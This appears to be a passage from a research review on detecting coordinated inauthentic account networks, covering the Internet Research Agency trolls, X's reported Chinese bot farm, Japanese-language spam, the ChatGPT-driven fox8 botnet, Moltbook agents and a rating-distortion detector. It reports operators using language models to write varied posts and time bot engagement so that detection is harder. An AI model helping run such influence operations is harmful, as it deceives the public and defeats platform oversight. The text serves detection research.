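Kim and colleagues found that tweets from the same role tended to cluster together, which isn't very surprising because Linvill and Warren had defined the roles by content. The roles became harder to distinguish after the 2016 election, so an analyst who clustered the later tweets might have found fewer families and wrongly concluded that some operators had left.

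### Rejoining the parts

Links between accounts can sometimes reconnect an operation that behavioural clustering has split. The agency's trolls retweeted one another, but *Engaging with others* found that they did so overwhelmingly within their own role, so a network of those retweets would largely reproduce the split. The exception was in mid-2015, when both Left and Right Trolls retweeted the News Feeds in large numbers. These retweets would connect three of the five roles, even though the Left and Right Trolls posed as political enemies.

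As with any co-action, the strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts outside the agency retweeted the same News Feeds, and an analyst can't learn that from the agency's accounts alone.

*Information flow estimation* (2022) looks for broader dependence by estimating the net flow of information between each pair of the agency's accounts. The largest flows came from the Right Trolls and News Feeds, which suggests that accounts with different behaviour were part of one overall structure. But the study leaves open whether genuine political accounts show the same pattern. They might, because left-wing users often respond to what right-wing users have just posted without anyone organising them.

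Following links also brings in people who have nothing to do with the operation. The trolls amplified more than 100,000 outside accounts, many of which belonged to real users with few followers. Behavioural clustering doesn't reliably remove them. *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022) clustered trolls and ordinary users by what they did and in what circumstances, and all three clusters contained both. Even the official lists contained errors. An earlier version of the congressional list included at least four people whom Linvill and Warren, working with journalists, found to have no connection with the agency.

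Several linked families can suggest that a campaign divided its work, but the analyst has to rule out independent specialists who sell posts, likes or followers to anyone. A single campaign is more likely if the links recur and few outsiders share them. Instructions or payments covering all the families would be even stronger evidence.

### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

The opposite mistake is to treat everything one farm does as a single campaign. On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Some of their posts warned that data centres were straining the electricity grid and raising bills. Axios reported the announcement under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), but also explained that American opposition to data centres was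 real.

The 200 accounts are 0.1% of the farm. DiResta reports that politicians were already calling the whole farm a campaign against data centres, which overstates the number of accounts involved a thousandfold. X named no accounts and no operator. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X also didn't explain the accounts' ties to China or what the rest of them were doing. X may have login records that tie all 200,000 accounts to one operator, but it hasn't published any.

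It isn't clear that even the 200 accounts were a separate campaign. DiResta asks whether they were dedicated to data centres or belonged to a much larger spam operation in which data centres were one theme. Their complete histories would help to answer that. A dedicated campaign would be likely if the accounts had posted only about electricity and data centres, and in the same few days. If they had also advertised gambling sites and praised Chinese cities, data centres might have been just one of the operation's subjects.

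Darren Linvill went looking for the posts. As Stan (2026), in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, explains, Linvill used a Clemson database that keeps material from suspended accounts, and searched for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement at all, and X had suspended each account after two or three posts. (Fifty-nine accounts with at least two posts each would have produced 118, so some of their posts probably lacked the hashtag.)

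Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts. Zero engagement doesn't quite prove this, because people can read a post without liking or answering it, but accounts that lasted for two or three posts can't have had much of an audience. The search also covered only one hashtag, so other posts by the 200 accounts may have drawn more engagement. In June, Linvill had said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) that the Clemson team hadn't found much Chinese activity on the subject, which is consistent with a very small campaign.

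The size of a farm doesn't show its effect, which depends on who reads the posts and whether those readers change their minds. A single successful account could easily have more effect than 100,000 that nobody follows. Engagement is usually very uneven. Most tweets from the networks that targeted the 2022 American midterms got no likes, but DiResta notes that one received 31,303 engagements.

Public opinion also does not show that the data-centre posts worked. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from a survey in February and March. The posts Linvill found were from January, before both surveys, so they are a poor explanation for the rise between them, especially when people had electricity bills and local building plans to worry about.

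### Shared tools and reassigned accounts

One organisation may have good reasons to use the same accounts for several campaigns. DiResta suspects that X's 200 accounts overlapped with an operation that OpenAI had described in June. OpenAI linked that operation to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. If DiResta is right, the farm could have served several clients, and one operator could have run its accounts for different purposes.

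Separate operators can also share tools. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, studied 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. They used the label on each tweet that recorded which app had sent it, and grouped apps with similar names. The largest group had 48 apps, each named "erased" followed by a number, and 1,453 accounts in a dozen operations had used them. One of these apps appeared in operations associated with Catalonia, Honduras, Mexico and Cuba.

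Pote and colleagues think a service probably rented the apps to unrelated clients. Daily activity within the group was almost uncorrelated, averaging 0.02 where 1 means perfect synchrony, as one would expect if the clients had separate aims. However, the shared name is weak evidence, since Twitter may have given such names to deleted apps. The data also covered only accounts that Twitter had removed, so the researchers couldn't see whether thousands of ordinary people had used the same apps. If so, the supposed rental service might have been a normal tool for scheduling tweets.

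An app can make genuine users' accounts act together without the users knowing. Pote and colleagues connected a test account to a web game called RoundYearFun, and the game's app then made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts on the subject. An analyst might detect this joint action across many players' accounts and wrongly suspect the players of organising it.

Reuse is easier to establish when an account's history shows a change of job. For example, several of the Internet Research Agency's Fearmongers briefly tweeted as Right Trolls before switching to the story about turkeys. The congressional list independently links both jobs to the agency. Without such a list, the same change might mean that the owner had sold the account or somebody had hijacked it. If login records continued unchanged through the switch, reuse by one operator would be much more likely.

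### Mostly spam in the Japanese-language stream

A large pool of accounts may have little to do with the campaigns it is known for. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese but had posts that X classified as Japanese. News reports had linked such accounts to Japanese political events. The researchers had every post that X classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026.

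The researchers looked for repeated text after removing emojis, links, spaces and other superficial variations. The most common text appeared in about 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of those matched exactly before the clean-up. The researchers counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one account had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. 734,173 accounts met this definition, or 69% of the Chinese-language accounts in the study, with about 495 million posts between them.

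The rule doesn't require all 734,173 accounts to share a text with one another. Two accounts can qualify by repeating the slogans of different groups, so the accounts are better understood as a collection of families than as one family.

The accounts' median age was 237 days at the end of the study, but the median time between an account's first and last post was only 1.8 days. Ichikawa and colleagues call the accounts disposable. X had suspended 97% of them, though, so their short lives may reflect X's enforcement as much as the operators' plans. The median gap between registrations was 8.9 seconds. With this many accounts, registrations spread randomly over the 23 months would have been only about a minute apart. The shorter gap suggests bulk registration, but it doesn't show that accounts registered one after another had the same owner.

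About 55% of the coordinated accounts' mentions went to other coordinated accounts, compared with 5% for other Chinese-language users. Among accounts that sent at least 1,000 mentions, the median coordinated account sent 2,465 to nine recipients. Some operators may have been inflating engagement with their own accounts. To identify them, researchers could check whether the mentions form closed circles and whether the accounts in each circle also share texts and registration times.

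The researchers used a language model to sort the texts by content, weighted by how often the accounts posted them:

| Content | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| No recoverable message | 29.88% |
| Everyday topics, such as food and weather | 23.57% |
| Money solicitation | 22.62% |
| Praise and good wishes | 18.26% |
| Sexual and dating solicitation | 2.54% |
| Political claims | 0.038% |

More than half of the posts asked for money or were empty strings, and very few were political. The model's labels often differed from those of human coders for individual categories, but using the human labels would have changed the political share only to 0.035%.

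A political campaign could still have been present. 0.038% of 495 million posts is about 188,000, which would be plenty for a campaign. The study also excluded accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese, the language one would expect in a serious attempt to influence Japanese voters. But describing all 734,173 accounts as a propaganda campaign on the basis of a few political posts would badly misrepresent what most of them did.

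Commercial spam can still have political effects. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) argues that spam can bury Chinese users' political posts whoever is behind it. Advertisements for sex under a blogger's post may push genuine replies out of sight even if the advertiser only wants customers. To show that anyone intended this effect, investigators would need evidence that the spam followed political topics, or that someone had ordered spammers to target them.

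### What sets off a wave

Ichikawa and colleagues could test this idea on a surge of spam that began on 13 November 2024. Two days earlier, a driver had killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, so the spam might have been an attempt to bury news of the attack. But on 8 November, X had also begun to pay users according to engagement from premium subscribers, which gave spammers a financial reason to post.

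The wording of the coordinated accounts' posts fits the payment scheme better than the attack. Only three of their 207,534 text posts used words specific to the attack, while 2.4% mentioned the scheme, about seven times the share among other Chinese-language users. Even so, the surge may not have been real, because posting by the other Chinese-language users also rose about sevenfold that day, and Ichikawa and colleagues can't rule out that X changed how it classified posts.

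A second surge is easier to trust because ordinary users' activity stayed level. The coordinated accounts went from 85,000 posts on 24 May 2025 to 953,000 the next day. Texts that hadn't appeared in April made up 78% of the volume over the following weeks, so an analyst matching exact texts might have concluded that a new operation had begun. However, many of the new texts were variations on "an opportunity to make money". Posts containing the word "opportunity" rose from almost none of the coordinated posts in March to about 38% in June. Their wording changed from month to month, but the family persisted. The researchers found no political event or change in X's rules that could explain the surge.

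On 6 October 2016, the Internet Research Agency's Left Trolls had their busiest day of the operation. The next day, WikiLeaks began to publish emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. The agency may have known about the leak and prepared left-wing readers for it. The timing is suggestive, more so because this was a record day and not an ordinary spike, but the 2016 campaign produced so many events that some coincidences were likely. An internal instruction from before the leak would show whether the agency had planned the activity around it.

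## Do families remain visible when language models write the posts?

The Chinese-language spammers on X often reused stock phrases with small variations, so researchers could still recognise them. A language model can write new text for every post. If the shoe shop in the invented example used one for its 30 advertising accounts, they would still post a line of advertising and a link every three hours, but no two lines would be the same.

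The effect of model-written posts depends on what a method compares. In the seven-letter code for promotional bots, D (duplicated text) would become Q (unique text), so TUMKZDL would change to TUMKZQL and the accounts might move to a different family. A search for pasted text would find nothing. Digital DNA based on types of action would stay the same, and SynchroTrap could still match accounts that log in from one IP address within the same hour.

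There is good reason to expect families to disappear, because a model can vary more than the wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial influence operation that used Claude, the company's language model, to decide when bots would comment on, like or share other people's posts, based on each account's political persona. If each persona has its own tastes, the accounts may act differently as well as write differently.

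There is also good reason to expect that accounts in a family will still resemble each other in other features when their text no longer does. A language model reduces the work of writing posts, but the operator still needs accounts, machines and something to promote, and the customer still has a deadline. Cao and colleagues' argument about these constraints does not depend on the text of the posts.

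Both expectations could be right for different observers, since outside researchers lose more than platforms do when the wording of public posts stops matching.

### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early test case, in which 1,140 Twitter accounts promoted cryptocurrency and apparently used ChatGPT to write posts and replies.

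When ChatGPT refused a request, it often described itself "as an AI language model", and some bots accidentally revealed themselves by posting the refusal as a tweet. Yang and Menczer searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, they judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output and the rest were likely bots. Some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which gave the botnet its name. The researchers then collected the 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three.

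This method is more likely to find careless operators. Yang and Menczer compare the botnet with the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase, and the two groups add up to 9,112 accounts. Every fox8 account in the study had therefore posted the phrase. The study misses any accounts run by the same operator that never posted it, as well as botnets whose operators checked their output. An operator who overlooks refusals may be careless about other things too, so fox8 may show more traces than a typical botnet of this kind.

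On average, each bot had about 14 followers within the botnet, and this number varied much less than follower counts usually do among real users. The bots were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as the other accounts that had posted the phrase were. Two of the three web domains dated from 8 February 2023 and the third from the next day, and all three led to the same IP address. Yang and Menczer had not used these details to select the accounts, so they are independent evidence that one party ran the websites, although that party could have hired someone else's botnet.

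Yang and Menczer speculate that a single probabilistic model determined what all the bots did. On average, 26% of a bot's tweets were original, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes, with standard deviations of 21 to 22 percentage points. But if all the bots had used the same fixed probabilities, a bot with 150 tweets, about the average number, would typically have been within about 4 points of the mean share of replies. Some bots had tweeted much less, which would widen the spread, but the bots may also have had different settings.

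Detecting generated text was a poor substitute for finding duplicates. An OpenAI classifier separated the fox8 bots from humans fairly well in a balanced test, with an F1 score of 0.84. But at the same threshold, it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious.

### Human-like actions and shifting content

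*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* examines how much the behaviour of each fox8 account varied over time. The researchers divided each account's history into groups of four actions and measured the distance between each group and all the account's earlier actions.

The bots' actions were about as steady as those of humans, with most distances between 0.1 and 0.3 for both, but their content shifted more. "Content" means the kind of material in a post, such as text, links, hashtags or images, and the measure ignores wording. A bot that alternated between stolen selfies and links could produce the same result even if a person had written every word. These results therefore can't be attributed to ChatGPT's prose, but they do show that a botnet account can have an ordinary-looking pattern of actions.

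The researchers also tested how well several kinds of evidence could separate coordinated accounts from others. These are the F1 scores:

| Evidence | fox8 | Average over 32 state-linked campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets of the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Timing of activity | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The fox8 test was much too easy for methods based on shared retweets, and probably for those based on timing. Its human accounts came from older datasets, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT appeared, so those people could hardly have retweeted the same posts as the bots in 2023. The almost perfect results may therefore overstate how well shared targets and timing still reveal bots when a language model writes the text.

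The state-linked campaigns provide a fairer comparison because the ordinary accounts had discussed similar topics in the same periods. Shared retweets did much worse there, while changes in behaviour still worked well. But the researchers didn't select these campaigns for their use of language models, and they trained their classifier on members of each campaign, using labels that an analyst who has just found an unfamiliar botnet wouldn't have.

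### Inferring owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. These agents are programs that use language models to act on a person's behalf, and people can post on the site only through them. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents.

Even there, 51.2% of the 345,580 comments were exact duplicates, and one comment appeared 10,637 times. An operator with access to a language model won't necessarily use it to write new text for every post.

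Zhang and colleagues looked for agents with a common owner using four signals:

- identical posts or comments under different names
- activity in the same ten-minute windows
- names that differed only in a number at the end
- replies to their own posts

They found at least one signal for 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, and conclude that nearly one agent in seven belonged to a coordinated campaign. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent that replies to itself may have no connection with any other agent. Of the agents counted, 1,183 replied to themselves. Some of these also showed other signals, but self-replies could be the only signal for up to a third of the total.

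Other signals are more persuasive. One group had 141 names made up of "coalition_node_" followed by a number. In its most closely timed pair, at least one agent was active in 64 of the 1,296 ten-minute windows in nine days, and both were active in 61 of those 64. Two agents that each picked about 62 windows at random would share only about three. Something must have linked the pair's timing, though it could have been a schedule that two owners had both copied.

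The largest operation that Zhang and colleagues identify consists of one message posted 2,411 times under 136 names. The message was a short machine-readable command to create units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. Such commands have to follow a set format, so 136 strangers who wanted the token might all have posted the same one. The repetition is therefore much weaker evidence of a common owner than a repeated sentence of ordinary prose would be. Records of who received the tokens would help show whether the names shared an owner.

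Zhang and colleagues had no ground truth about who owned the agents. They acknowledge that their signals may miss subtler coordination, but the signals may also group agents whose owners have no connection to each other.

### Likeness caused by a shared model

Accounts that use the same language model may resemble one another even if they have different operators. Two shops that ask the same model for a cheerful shoe advertisement may well get texts of similar length, structure and vocabulary. The model works like a template that many unrelated customers share, so similarity is weaker evidence of a common operator.

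The search that uncovered fox8 returned 9,112 accounts. A sample suggests that 24% of them, or about 2,200, were bots, and fox8 made up only 1,140 of these. That would leave roughly 1,000 other bots that posted the same phrase without linking to the three websites, though the sample had only 100 accounts and the true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,800. An analyst who clustered accounts by that phrase would have put all these bots in one family, but the phrase came from ChatGPT and was not evidence of who ran them.

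Timing can likewise make unrelated accounts look like a family. On Moltbook, the median wait for a post's first comment was 16 seconds, a speed any automated agent can easily match. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the owners' time zones, and thousands of unrelated owners live in the same time zone.

One operator can also use several models, as did a Chinese influence operator mentioned in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Clustering by a model's style could therefore split one operator's accounts. As a control, researchers could ask unrelated people to run accounts with the same model and similar instructions. Accounts in a suspected family would have to be clearly more alike than these before their similarity counted as evidence of a common operator.

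### Networks that companies found in 2026

Companies' threat reports describe more recent operations. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found generative AI in every covert influence network it describes, though some networks used it only for profile pictures. A commercial operation in Israel connected an AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which posted relevant comments to make the network's main accounts and pages look popular.

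Meta identified these networks from their behaviour, technical indicators and the links between accounts, and concluded that behavioural detection still works. This supports the view that families remain visible in features other than the text of their posts. But the report can only include networks that Meta caught, so it can't show how many escaped notice.

Two scam networks in the report show which features can remain. One used AI-generated pictures as bait on more than 500,000 accounts and pages. The operators put coded strings in the posts, probably to track their campaigns, and ran a very large number of accounts from a few devices. Outside researchers could have seen the strings but not the devices.

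The other network had more than 575,000 dormant accounts, most of them from Pakistan. They had posted little or nothing, so there was almost no behaviour to cluster. Meta found them through registration data and through computer-generated names that a Hindi speaker would be very unlikely to choose. Meta thinks one group probably made the accounts for another to use, though the same people may have done both. A family based on registration data may therefore lead to a supplier instead of the operator who later controls the accounts.

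Shared targets can also connect accounts that don't share a source of text. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which also covers the posts about data centres, describes two sets of X accounts. One set posted ChatGPT-generated comments and cartoons about American tariffs. The other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, and none of its posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

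OpenAI connected the two sets of accounts because accounts in one reposted the other's material, and accounts from both quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. Every account that quoted the post looked inauthentic and dated from late 2025, which makes the match hard to attribute to chance. OpenAI was itself the target of the false claims, but X appears to have suspended the accounts independently. OpenAI was more cautious about a possible link to an earlier Chinese operation, because it reports only that accounts in both had shared the same images.

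In another case, many accounts promoted the same organisation, a pattern that new wording for each post would not have hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who generated posts for five platforms. Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed research organisation in Israel. Some of the accounts carried the institute's name, while others posed as ordinary people and did little except share its articles.

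The shared destination did not show how the institute was organised. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

### Detecting the effect first

If accounts no longer resemble one another, researchers could look first for their combined effect. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method that uses neither the text of posts nor the similarity between accounts. Its main example is product ratings.

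The method first compares a product's ratings in one period with its usual ratings, without looking at who posted them. Some difference will arise by chance, so the researchers subtract the amount they would expect:

d = observed difference − difference expected by chance

Suppose a product usually gets equal numbers of four-star and five-star ratings, and then receives 30 five-star ratings in a row. Half of these ratings are one star higher than usual, so the difference is 0.5. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.07 on average, so d is 0.43.

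The method then scores each account by adding up d for every rating the account gave, using the value for the period in which it gave that rating. An account that rated products in eight periods like this one would score about 3.4. For an ordinary account, positive and negative values should mostly cancel out if the products' usual ratings haven't changed.

All the attacks in the tests were artificial. Some tests were complete simulations, and in others Guo and colleagues inserted false ratings from invented accounts into real Amazon review histories. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a planted account scores higher than a comparison account, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

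The new method scored 0.500 when each planted account took part only once, and 0.797 when the same false ratings came from fewer accounts that each took part 16 times. But counting how often each account appeared scored 1.000 in the second test, because few real reviewers appeared so often. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave each planted account a twin with identical activity but no manipulated ratings. Counting was then useless, while the new method scored 0.744.

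The method may work best combined with co-action networks. In an artificial mixture of accounts that distorted ratings and accounts that repeatedly acted together, the better of the two methods scored 0.750 alone, and a simple combination of the two scored 0.874. Guo and colleagues did not test the method on accounts run with language models, but changing the wording of reviews would not affect the scores.

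The method requires accounts that the platform can follow from one action to the next, so it would be little help with accounts that act once and disappear. A product's ratings can also change for honest reasons, such as a design fault or a new season, and people who review it then may get high scores without having coordinated. The method also doesn't sort accounts into families. If two rival operators inflate the ratings of the same products, both sets of accounts may score highly, and the scores won't show which accounts belong to which operator.
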